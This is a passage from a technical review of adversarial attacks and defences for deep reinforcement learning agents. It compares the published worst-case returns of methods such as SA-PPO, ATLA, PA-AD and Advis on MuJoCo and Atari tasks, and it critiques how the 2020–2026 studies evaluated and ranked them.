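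The director chooses only three numbers on Hopper, compared with 11 for SA-RL, but PA-AD needs full access to the agent's network. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained director would produce the most harmful attack, as would a perfectly trained SA-RL attacker, but in practice the two differ in how easily they learn. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SA-RL left an undefended agent with a score of 20. With the same budget and number of training steps, PA-AD reduced the score to −21.

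PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training adversary. Sun and colleagues compared it on Hopper with SA-PPO and with the full version of ATLA, which has memory and the penalty:

| Hopper, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 856 |
| ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,232 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 | 1,529 |

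Each of the two adversarially trained agents outscored the other under the kind of attack it had trained with, ATLA under SA-RL and PA-ATLA under PA-AD. The same pattern appeared on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, although ATLA's lead under SA-RL was small on all three. On Hopper, PA-ATLA led by 1,289 points under PA-AD but by only 297 when comparing each agent's lowest score, because the older SA-RL attack harmed PA-ATLA more than PA-AD did.

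Sun and colleagues rank the agents by their average return over five attacks, including random noise. This is a poor measure of worst-case performance because adding a harmless attack to the list raises the average. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 against 3,178), but its lowest return is below ATLA's (1,042 against 1,224).

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), trains the agent without a learned attacker, to avoid training a second policy. The agent learns to estimate its return under the worst permitted attack and updates its policy to raise both this estimate and its ordinary return. The paper compares WocaR-RL with SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA and PA-ATLA, but its ATLA and PA-ATLA scores come from the researchers' own reproductions, so they belong in a separate comparison from the scores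 above.

### SA-PPO's Hopper score through successive papers

SA-PPO is the easiest defence to follow over time, because all the later papers used it as a baseline. The table gives its return on Hopper with $\epsilon = 0.075$ throughout, next to that of plain PPO:

| Paper | Attack | SA-PPO | Plain PPO | SA-PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | None | 3,704 | 3,168 | Original |
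| | MAD | 3,443 | 1,505 | Original |
| | Robust Sarsa | 1,236 | 779 | Original |
| | Robust Sarsa with MAD | 1,224 | 734 | Original |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 2020 | None | 3,585 | 2,741 | Retrained |
| | MAD | 3,165 | 1,524 | Retrained |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | None | 3,705 | 3,167 | Possibly retrained |
| | MAD | 2,652 | 1,410 | Possibly retrained |
| | Robust Sarsa | 1,130 | 794 | Possibly retrained |
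| | SA-RL | 1,076 | 636 | Possibly retrained |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | PA-AD | 856 | 160 | Apparently as in the row above |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they don't all test the same agent. Oikarinen and colleagues trained new agents for about twice as many steps as the original paper. The agent in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues may be the original, since its return without an attack is almost identical. But according to that paper's appendix, they trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. Random noise also reduced this agent's return to 2,710 but had no effect on the original agent. Sun and colleagues repeat the 2021 scores for the older attacks exactly and add PA-AD, so they probably attacked the same agent as the 2021 paper.

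Retraining an agent can change its score more than adding a new attack does. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lowest return under attack rose from 2,076 in 2020 to 2,908 in 2021, even though the 2021 tests added the SA-RL attack. Adding an attack can't raise the worst-case return of an unchanged agent, so either the agent was different or the older attacks were run less well in 2021. PA-AD then reduced the score to 1,042.

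The claim that SA-PPO beats undisturbed training still holds on Hopper. SA-PPO scored higher than plain PPO under every attack, by 490 points under the most harmful attack of 2020 and by 696 under PA-AD. However, the later attacks showed that the early scores were not close to the worst case. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen SA-PPO's penalty weight for the 2021 comparison using the same attacks whose results they reported. PA-AD came later, so it was a held-out test for SA-PPO and ATLA.

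All these scores are historical. A re-evaluation in 2026 changed several of them.

### Upper and lower bounds on the worst case

Suppose researchers try attackers $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_K$ against an agent with policy $\pi$. The lowest return they find is only an upper bound on the worst case. A guarantee would need a lower bound $L$ as well:

$$L \;\le\; \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) \;\le\; \min_{k} J(\pi, \nu_k)$$

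For SA-PPO on Hopper, the right-hand side fell from 1,224 to 856 as attacks improved. This bound is also noisy, because each $J(\pi, \nu_k)$ is an average over 50 episodes. SA-PPO's score of 1,076 under SA-RL has a standard deviation of 791, which gives a standard error of about 112. Picking the lowest of 100 to 200 such averages tends to select one that is low partly by chance, so the selected attacker needs to be rerun on new episodes, as in the JaxNav worst-case tests.

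A lower bound requires a calculation that covers all possible attacks. Convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no permitted observation would change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a defended Pong agent at every step of their test games, which guarantees its score from those starting positions.

The calculation becomes impractical when an attacker can change some actions. If they could choose between two actions at 20 steps, there would be more than a million possible sequences. On Hopper the actions are continuous, so convex relaxation can only bound how much an attack can change the torques. Bounding the return would also require bounds on how the simulated body reacts over the rest of the episode. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open, and none of the Hopper scores above comes with a certified lower bound.

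Oikarinen and colleagues propose two measures for tasks with separate, countable actions. The Absolute Worst-Case Reward checks every sequence of actions that the network's output ranges allow. It is a true lower bound if the policy and the environment are both deterministic, but its cost grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The Greedy Worst-Case Reward follows only one sequence:

1. At each step, it calculates the range of scores that the network could give each action under any permitted observation.
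2. It keeps the actions that could come out on top.
3. From these, it takes the action with the lowest score on the true observation.
4. It adds up the rewards until the episode ends.

The computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the length of the episode, but it gives an estimate without a guarantee. The estimate can be too high, because a different sequence might do more harm, or too low, because the calculated ranges may include actions that no attacker could cause. In a short test on the game Freeway, the estimate matched the absolute measure exactly at three budgets. At the other two budgets, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the remaining three.

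The greedy measure can still show that a high score under an ordinary attack is weak evidence of robustness. In the game RoadRunner, SA-DQN, the version of SA-PPO for games with discrete actions, scored 44,300 under a standard gradient attack but had a Greedy Worst-Case Reward of 0. RADIAL scored about 45,000 on both measures. This result doesn't prove that an attacker could reduce SA-DQN's score to 0. RADIAL's training also directly tightens the kind of output range this measure uses, so its advantage may overstate the real difference in robustness.

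### Adaptive attacks in sequential tasks

Researchers had already found that defences for image classifiers could fail against better attacks. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry that broke 13 published defences. Both that study and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of how the defence works. If a standard attack fails only because the defence gives it misleading gradients, a different search may succeed.

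Learned attackers such as SA-RL adapt partly automatically, because they train against the agent they attack. But researchers still choose what the attacker can control, how long it trains and which settings to try. Zhang and colleagues searched for attacker learning rates around those used in ATLA's training when attacking ATLA agents, and around the agent's learning rates when attacking agents trained without an adversary. An adaptive evaluation would also try attackers unlike the one used for training. The Hopper results for PA-ATLA show that this can mean using an older attack.

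Adaptive attacks are harder to carry out in sequential tasks than in classification. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but a changed action may be harmless or even useful. Any harm may also appear only many steps later, so the attacker has to learn which mistakes cause it. If that learning fails, as it did for SA-RL in Pong, a vulnerable agent can look robust. When an agent has memory, a false observation can also affect its later actions, so Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker memory too when they tested LSTM agents.

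Rerunning an attack with a larger budget takes little compute and can show that the attack is weak. A larger budget includes every attack that a smaller one allows, so the true worst-case return can't rise. In the MAD tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-PPO's return on Walker2d rose from 3,264 to 3,652 when $\epsilon$ doubled from 0.075 to 0.15. The standard errors are above 200, so chance could explain the increase. But if doubling the budget doesn't lower the return, the attack probably wasn't close to the worst case.

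## Six defences tested against 2,328 trained attackers

The papers of 2020 to 2022 attacked their agents in different ways and with different amounts of effort. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences with the same procedure. They trained 2,328 attackers against each defence on each task and reported the lowest return any of them caused. Their own defence, Advis, ranked first on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but its rank on Walker2d depends on which attacks are included and how the results are summarised.

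The other five defences were SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. Every agent trained with PPO for 2 million steps and used a network with two layers of 64 units. The researchers tested each defence on its own, so ATLA lacked the memory and penalty of its full version.

### How Advis trains an agent

Advis (adversarial importance sampling) uses episodes in which nobody attacked the agent to estimate what the agent would have earned under attack. Convex relaxation first gives the range of torques that a false observation within the budget could cause. From this range Advis takes a pessimistic probability $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each action in the episode, using the same rule as RADIAL. It then multiplies the episode's return by the weight

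$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the episode. If an attack could halve the probability of a good action at each of three steps, those steps multiply the weight by one eighth. Training then raises the weighted average return, or reduces its shortfall from the ordinary return. Over 1,000 steps such a product can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, so Advis works on short stretches of an episode, can rescale the weights to add up to one, and increases the budget gradually during training. It needs no second network and no extra simulation, whereas ATLA needs both and WocaR-RL needs a second network.

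### The attackers and their cost

The harm done by Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD depends heavily on their training settings. Andam and colleagues therefore trained an attacker for every combination of settings on a fixed grid and repeated each combination with three seeds. They report how much computation this took in their companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

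| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate, smoothness penalty, update speed of the target network | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | Two learning rates, entropy bonus, method of limiting the shifts, initial randomness | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | Two learning rates, network type, entropy bonus, PPO's clipping range | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
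| Total | | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

These figures are for one defence on one task. Testing six defences on three tasks takes about 24,900 CPU-hours, or 16 days on a 64-core machine, not counting the work of choosing which agents to test. Training the 2,328 attackers takes about 4.2 billion simulator steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as training the agent itself, so few research groups will repeat this evaluation for every new method.

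According to Andam and colleagues, earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers, and they tested 6 to 14 times as many configurations. They seem to be counting seeds as well as settings, since 1,296 is six times 216 and 432 is about 14 times 30. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had already tried 100 to 200 SA-RL settings per agent, about as many as the 200 in the new grid. Andam and colleagues go further by searching three kinds of attack this thoroughly and repeating every setting.

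### Whether strong attack settings transfer

A cheaper approach would be to find a strong attack setting once and use it against every defence. Andam and colleagues tested whether this works:

1. They trained 432 PA-AD attackers, one per combination of settings, against each of the six defences.
2. For each defence they listed the 5 per cent of settings, about 22, that left the agent with the lowest returns.
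3. They measured how far these lists overlapped between defences.

Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose settings 1 to 5 are the strongest against one defence and settings 4 to 8 against another. The lists share two of the eight settings, so their similarity is 0.25. Two lists of 22 that share half their settings have a similarity of 11/33, or 0.33. If the lists were drawn at random, they would share about one setting, for a similarity of about 0.03.

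The researchers found low similarity and conclude that the best attack settings for one defence are often ineffective against another. If so, a study that reuses one setting can get its ranking backwards, as in this invented example:

| Attacked return (invented) | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| Older defence | 900 | 2,500 |
| Newer defence | 3,000 | 700 |

Researchers who tuned their attack on the older defence would choose X and report a score of 900 for the older defence and 3,000 for the newer one. The newer defence would look more than three times as good, although Y reduces its score to 700. This error probably favours new methods, because published attack settings were tuned against the defences that existed at the time.

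The overlap between the lists is only indirect evidence of this danger. If 100 settings did almost equal harm, chance would determine which 22 made the list, and the lists from two runs against the same defence might also overlap little. Comparing lists from different attacker seeds against one defence would have shown how much of the mismatch is due to chance. A more direct test would be to take the setting that is strongest against one defence, use it on another, and measure how far the return stays above the second defence's own minimum. Andam and colleagues report neither check and tested transfer only for PA-AD.

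Their conclusion is still plausible. In 2020, Robust Sarsa's smoothness penalty strengthened the attack in one test and weakened it in another. PA-AD is also a hard test of the claim, because Sun and colleagues had found it less sensitive to its settings than SA-RL.

A shared grid is easier to reproduce than the separate learning-rate ranges Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, but it may miss the settings that work best against a particular defence.

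### Ranking by mean, minimum and CVaR

Ranking the defences requires summarising the hundreds of returns each one earned under attack. In the invented example below, nine of ten attackers leave agent A with 4,000 points and the tenth leaves it with 100, while agent B earns 3,000 against all ten.

| Summary of ten attacks (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,610 | 3,000 |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
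| CVaR at level 0.5 | 3,220 | 3,000 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 2,050 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 100 | 3,000 |

A ranks first by both mean and median, even though an attacker who finds the tenth setting can defeat it every time. Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they compared five real agents under 432 PA-AD attacks. An agent with catastrophic failures ranked above one with none on both measures.

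For $K$ attackers, with their returns sorted from lowest to highest as $J_{(1)}, \dots, J_{(K)}$, CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} J_{(k)}, \qquad m = \alpha K$$

With $m = 1$ this is the minimum, and with $m = K$ it is the mean. Plotting this average against $\alpha$ shows whether an agent's failures are isolated or common. Andam and colleagues plotted it for $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis beat every other defence over the whole range. On Walker2d, it beat SA-PPO only up to about $\alpha = 0.02$, after which SA-PPO was ahead. If the curve covers all 2,328 attackers, the preferred method on Walker2d changes once the average includes more than about the 47 strongest.

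The researchers suggest choosing $\alpha$ by application, with a small value where rare failures are unacceptable. But $\alpha$ is a share of the grid, not the probability of an event. Adding many useless attackers to the grid raises CVaR at a fixed level, as it does the mean, but leaves the minimum unchanged. An attacker who can train against the agent will also keep only the strongest attack. The minimum is therefore the right summary for a claim about the worst case, and on Walker2d it favours Advis. SA-PPO's better results at larger $\alpha$ matter if the attacker has few attempts and no way of knowing which settings work.

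Andam and colleagues ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes, compared with 50 in the earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, which makes each score much less noisy. But each score is the interquartile mean of its episodes, which discards the lowest quarter. Suppose an attack makes a robot fall in 20 per cent of episodes, earning 200 points, while the other episodes earn 4,000. The ordinary mean is 3,240, but the interquartile mean is 4,000, as if the attack had done nothing. Taking the minimum over attackers can't recover these failures, because the averaging has already removed them.

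### Returns with and without attack

The table gives each agent's return without an attack and its lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack. The attack budgets are the usual 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
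| SA-PPO | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis leads the runner-up by 39 per cent on Hopper and 33 per cent on Walker2d, but by only 2 per cent on HalfCheetah. Without attacks, however, its nominal return on Hopper is the lowest of the six, 27 per cent below SA-PPO's, and on Walker2d it is 28 per cent below WocaR-RL's. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer one of the other agents.

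The table omits plain PPO, so readers can't tell how much each defence reduces nominal return compared with undisturbed training, or whether the weakest defences protect the agent at all. WocaR-RL, for example, fell to −89 on HalfCheetah, and an undefended agent might have done no worse.

The ranking of the older methods also changed from the one that Sun and colleagues had found with the same budgets. The next table compares the lowest attacked returns of SA-PPO and PA-ATLA in the two studies:

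| Task | SA-PPO, 2021 | PA-ATLA, 2021 | SA-PPO, 2026 | PA-ATLA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 3,840 | 3,796 | 1,934 |
| Hopper | 856 | 1,529 | 1,129 | 615 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 2,248 | 401 | 1,624 |

PA-ATLA was ahead on all three tasks in 2021, but only on Walker2d in 2026. The larger set of attackers can't fully explain the change, because SA-PPO's score rose on two of the tasks. The 2026 study also trained new agents with new code on a newer version of the tasks, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

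### Whether fewer attackers would have been enough

Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, caused the lowest return in ten of the 18 pairs of defence and task, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time, but leaving it out would have changed only one entry in the table, raising Advis's score on HalfCheetah by 8 points. Nobody could have known this beforehand, because PA-AD had been the strongest attack on most agents in the 2021 tests.

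If the tests had left out Robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA would have ranked first on Walker2d by more than 1,500 points. It scored 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,736 under PA-AD, the two attacks that learn a policy, while Advis scored 2,155 and 3,620. Robust Sarsa reduced PA-ATLA's score to 1,624. As on Hopper in 2021, the most damaging attack was older than the one PA-ATLA had trained against.

Andam and colleagues also tested whether random search could replace the grid. They attacked PA-ATLA agents with Robust Sarsa, drawing 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings from the same ranges as the grid's 144 settings. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid did, though the larger ones came closer. The researchers also prefer the grid because it adds no randomness to the evaluation.

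The grid had many more attempts than the random search, so this result doesn't show that it is more efficient. Even if random settings were as good as grid settings, the best of 56 random settings would beat the best of 144 grid settings only 28 per cent of the time. A random search would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the strongest 5 per cent of settings after 56 draws, compared with 30 per cent after seven. A fair test would give both methods 144 settings. For a group that can't run the full grid, a few dozen random settings per kind of attack look like a sensible compromise, provided the group tunes them against each defence separately.

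### How the study chose its agents

The researchers used the same attackers to select agents and to evaluate them. For each defence, they trained agents with many settings and discarded those with poor nominal returns. They tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers and dropped the fragile ones. They then ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and reported the one that did best.

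The best of several noisy scores is usually partly lucky, so the reported minimums are probably too high. All six defences went through the same procedure, which limits the effect on their ranking, but a defence with more candidates has more chances of a lucky score. The paper's appendix lists 135 combinations of training settings for Advis, not counting the choice between its three versions of the loss, and at most 72 each for SA-PPO and RADIAL. ATLA's search was larger than any of these, but the difference in search size favours Advis over its closest rivals on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

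Advis also collected its training data from five simulators in parallel, while the other defences used two. It therefore learned from larger batches, and its search included higher learning rates. On HalfCheetah it trained in 0.87 hours, less than plain PPO's 1.18. With batches close in size to those of the other defences, it took 1.67 hours, still less than SA-PPO's 2.19. The researchers did not isolate the effect of batch size on robustness. Training an SA-PPO agent with five simulators would have shown whether larger batches contribute to Advis's higher scores.

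Equal training time may have held back other defences. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, which introduced WocaR-RL, trained RADIAL and the ATLA methods for twice as many steps as WocaR-RL on these three tasks, because RADIAL needed longer to converge and ATLA also had to train its adversary. The 2026 comparison trained every defence for 2 million steps, so it measures which does best on a short training run. It left out a seventh method, ACoE (adversarial counterfactual error), because ACoE hadn't converged within that limit.

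Further tests with fewer defences agree with the main results, but all come from the same team, which designed Advis and wrote the code for the other defences. On Swimmer, Advis had a minimum of 78, compared with 74 for SA-PPO's penalty and 56 for RADIAL. When the base algorithm was A3C, a version of A2C that runs several copies of the agent at once, Advis came first under Robust Sarsa on the three main tasks, although it led by only 4 points on Hopper. The main comparison used a small network throughout, and none of the tasks used camera images.

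Robust Sarsa also passed a basic check, because returns fell or stayed almost level as the researchers increased the budget. In the MAD tests of 2020, SA-PPO's return on Walker2d had risen with the budget. Under Robust Sarsa, doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 on Walker2d cut Advis's return from 3,190 to 910, but tripling it on HalfCheetah lowered RADIAL's return by only 7 points. Either the RADIAL agent barely reacts to false readings of this size, or Robust Sarsa can't find the ones that would harm it.

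The study could have reduced the selection problem without training more attackers, for instance by choosing agents using one attacker seed and half of the settings, then grading them with the other seeds and settings. Excluding one kind of attack from the selection altogether would have been a harder test, and the Walker2d results suggest that Robust Sarsa would have been the one to exclude.

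## How the choice of baselines changes a ranking: two 2026 papers read together

Advis came first on all three tasks when each of its five rivals ran alone. In the same month, Andam and colleagues published *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which tests some of the same defences both alone and combined with SA-Reg, the penalty in SA-PPO. The two papers use the same attacker counts, perturbation budgets and network, and report identical scores for the three defences they share. The second paper does not test Advis, but when its combined methods are added to the ranking, Advis loses first place on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

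### Adding SA-Reg to other defences

The table gives the lowest return that any of the 2,328 attackers caused:

| Lowest attacked return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg alone (SA-PPO) | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |

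Adding the penalty raised both methods' returns on every task under all three kinds of attack. WocaR-RL improved most, from −88.8 to 4,396.7 on HalfCheetah and from 184.9 to 4,444.1 on Walker2d.

On Hopper, WocaR-RL and RADIAL add almost nothing to the SA-Reg penalty. Adding WocaR-RL raises SA-Reg's score by 22 points, and adding RADIAL lowers it by 75. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL and SA-Reg each fail alone but do very well together, which could not have been predicted from their separate scores.

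The penalty reduces WocaR-RL's nominal return by 16 per cent on HalfCheetah and 25 per cent on Walker2d, but raises RADIAL's by 30 and 47 per cent. It is not obvious why a penalty on reacting to observations would help when nobody is attacking, so the agents trained with RADIAL alone may have learned badly.

Another problem is that the WocaR-RL score of −88.8 seems to come from a version of the method with one of its two parts removed. According to the Advis paper, the full 2022 method already includes a form of SA-Reg, weighted more heavily in states where a wrong action could be disastrous. But Andam and colleagues tested the defences without SA-Reg to isolate what each contributes, and their search lists one robustness weight for WocaR-RL where the full method has two. Much of the gain from adding SA-Reg may therefore come from restoring something close to the missing part.

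### What the bounds explain

Andam and colleagues explain the gains with upper bounds on the return an agent loses under the worst attack. They derive the bounds from a 2017 theorem that compares the returns of two policies. Here these are $\pi$, the agent's behaviour without an attack, and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, its behaviour under the worst attack. The theorem contains a function of the state that researchers can choose freely, and each choice gives a different bound. Setting it to zero gives the SA-Reg bound from the first section, $2 r_{\max} \bar{D} / (1-\gamma)^2$. Setting it to the agent's value function gives a bound for RADIAL:

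$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\, a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \bar{D}$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the agent's average action in state $s$, and $A_{\max}$ is its largest absolute value. The first term measures the harm done by the actions an attacker provokes, but only in states the robot visits when nobody attacks it. RADIAL's training reduces this term. An attacked robot soon reaches other states, such as one where it leans too far forward, and the second term accounts for this shift. The second term is proportional to $\bar{D}$, the average change in the agent's action probabilities. SA-Reg reduces $\bar{D}$, so the two losses complement each other.

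The bound for WocaR-RL is less informative:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \bar{D}$$

$A_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage of an action when the attack continues afterwards. By a standard identity, which the paper uses in another proof, the first term on the right is exactly minus the gap on the left. Writing $G$ for the gap turns the bound into

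$$G \le -G + \frac{4 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \bar{D} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G \le \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \bar{D}$$

This is the same bound as SA-Reg's, so the whole guarantee comes from the penalty. That fits WocaR-RL's poor results when used alone, but it doesn't explain why combining the two methods beats SA-Reg alone by 4,000 points on Walker2d. A plausible informal reason is that WocaR-RL teaches the agent which actions remain good if attacks continue, while SA-Reg makes it harder for an attacker to change the agent's current action.

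### Robustness as a constraint

The companion paper also introduces three methods called RaC (robustness as a constraint). Earlier methods fix the penalty weight $\lambda$ before training, whereas RaC-SA and RaC-RADIAL adjust it as they go:

1. The designer chooses $\eta$, the share of its return that the agent may lose under attack.
2. After collecting a batch of episodes, the program estimates the loss under attack from the SA-Reg or RADIAL bound.
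3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimate exceeds the permitted loss and lowers it otherwise.
4. PPO updates the policy, with $\lambda$ as the weight on the bound.

RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

Among the eight methods in the companion paper, RaC-SA had the best worst-case score on HalfCheetah, and RaC-RADIAL had the best on Hopper and Walker2d. The adaptive weight may not be the cause of these results, because the other methods increase the attack budget gradually during the first three quarters of training and the RaC methods don't.

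The constraint may also be nearly impossible to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is at most $100\, r_{\max}$, so an $\eta$ of 20 per cent permits a loss of at most $20\, r_{\max}$. RaC-SA's estimate of the loss is $20{,}000\, r_{\max} \bar{D}$, which stays within that limit only if $\bar{D}$ is 0.001 or less. If training never brings $\bar{D}$ that low, $\lambda$ rises to the maximum the researchers set and stays there, much like an ordinary fixed weight. The paper doesn't report how $\lambda$ changed.

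The researchers also chose $\eta$ separately for each task. RaC-SA's reported scores match the results for $\eta$ set to 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, 20 per cent on Hopper and 10 per cent on Walker2d. With $\eta$ at 20 per cent on HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack alone reduced RaC-SA's return to 4,435, below the worst-case score of RADIAL with SA-Reg. RaC-SA's first place on that task therefore depends on tuning $\eta$.

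### Advis against the combined methods

Neither paper compares Advis with the combined or RaC methods. The following table makes that comparison by joining their results, so it is not a published ranking:

| Lowest attacked return | Paper | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single defence other than Advis | Advis paper | 4,028 | 1,129 | 1,624 |
| Advis | Advis paper | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
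| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | Companion | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | Companion | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | Companion | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RaC-RADIAL | Companion | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | Companion | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Advis beats every defence used alone, but both combinations beat it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL with SA-Reg scores more than twice as high as Advis, and its nominal return is also slightly higher (4,800 against 4,627). Advis scores highest on Hopper, but only 82 points above RaC-RADIAL.

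The comparison has several weaknesses. Before the full evaluation, the Advis paper screened its agents against 20 randomly chosen attackers, while the companion paper used 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, which could favour agents that resist Robust Sarsa in particular. Each paper also ran its own search for training settings, and the companion paper doesn't list the settings it tried for the combinations. These differences could plausibly explain the 286-point gap between Advis and WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on HalfCheetah, but probably not the 2,289-point gap on Walker2d.

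The most important missing result is for Advis combined with SA-Reg. There is reason to expect the SA-Reg penalty to help, because Advis becomes unstable when an attack changes the agent's action probabilities a lot, and SA-Reg limits those changes. But on Hopper, RADIAL with SA-Reg scored lower than SA-Reg alone, so a gain isn't guaranteed.

### Testing components and testing packages

Both designs are legitimate because they answer different questions. Testing each loss alone shows how well it works, while testing combinations shows what somebody who wants a robust agent should use, since losses can be combined. The Advis paper supports the claim that Advis is the strongest of six defences tested separately on these tasks, but not a recommendation to use it on Walker2d, where a combination of two older methods did much better.

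The same issue arises when researchers remove part of a rival method. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, introduced ACoE, the method that the Advis paper left out. One of their baselines, Protected, keeps a set of policies and learns at test time which of them works best against the attacker, over 800 complete episodes. They tested it with and without this adaptation and compared both versions with A3B, the stronger version of ACoE:

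| Return under PA-AD | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | 4,478 | 2,580 | 4,931 | 3,205 |
| Protected with adaptation | 4,411 | 2,896 | 5,803 | 4,312 |
| Protected without adaptation | 2,331 | 2,210 | 4,480 | 3,103 |

A3B beats the reduced version on all four tasks but the full version on only one. Belaire and colleagues exclude the full version when they mark the best scores, because a self-driving car can't adapt to an attacker by crashing repeatedly. That is a good reason to exclude adaptation for cars, but a weaker one for programs that play computer games. The paper prints both rows, so readers can choose the comparison that suits their application.

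### Equal steps, equal time and equal tuning

Every agent in the two 2026 papers trained for 2 million steps, but the methods need very different amounts of computing time. The table shows how long each took and how many steps it could complete in the 2.19 hours that SA-PPO needs:

| Method | Hours for 2 million steps | Steps in 2.19 hours |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 | 3.7 million |
| Advis, batch size close to the others' | 1.67 | 2.6 million |
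| SA-PPO | 2.19 | 2.0 million |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 2.53 | 1.7 million |
| ATLA | 2.53 | 1.7 million |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 2.76 | 1.6 million |
| RaC-RADIAL | 3.01 | 1.5 million |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 1.0 million |

An equal time limit would favour Advis over the combinations by allowing it more steps, though nobody has tested whether those steps would improve its results. An equal number of steps is the fairer limit when data are hard to collect, as on a real robot. Researchers must still decide whether to count the adversary's steps as well as the agent's. The Advis paper's pseudocode counts the two separately, so ATLA uses about 4 million simulator steps in total.

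A fixed number of training steps can also exclude a baseline from a comparison. This happened to ACoE, which has more to learn than the other defences. When the agent receives an observation, ACoE assigns probabilities to the nearby states that could be the true one. The A3B version gives a state a high probability if showing this observation in its place would change the agent's action about as much as the strongest available attack would, since an attacker would then have good reason to show it. Training then discourages actions that earn less in these likely states than in the observed one. ACoE needs two extra networks for this, one to estimate the accumulated error and another to predict rewards in nearby states.

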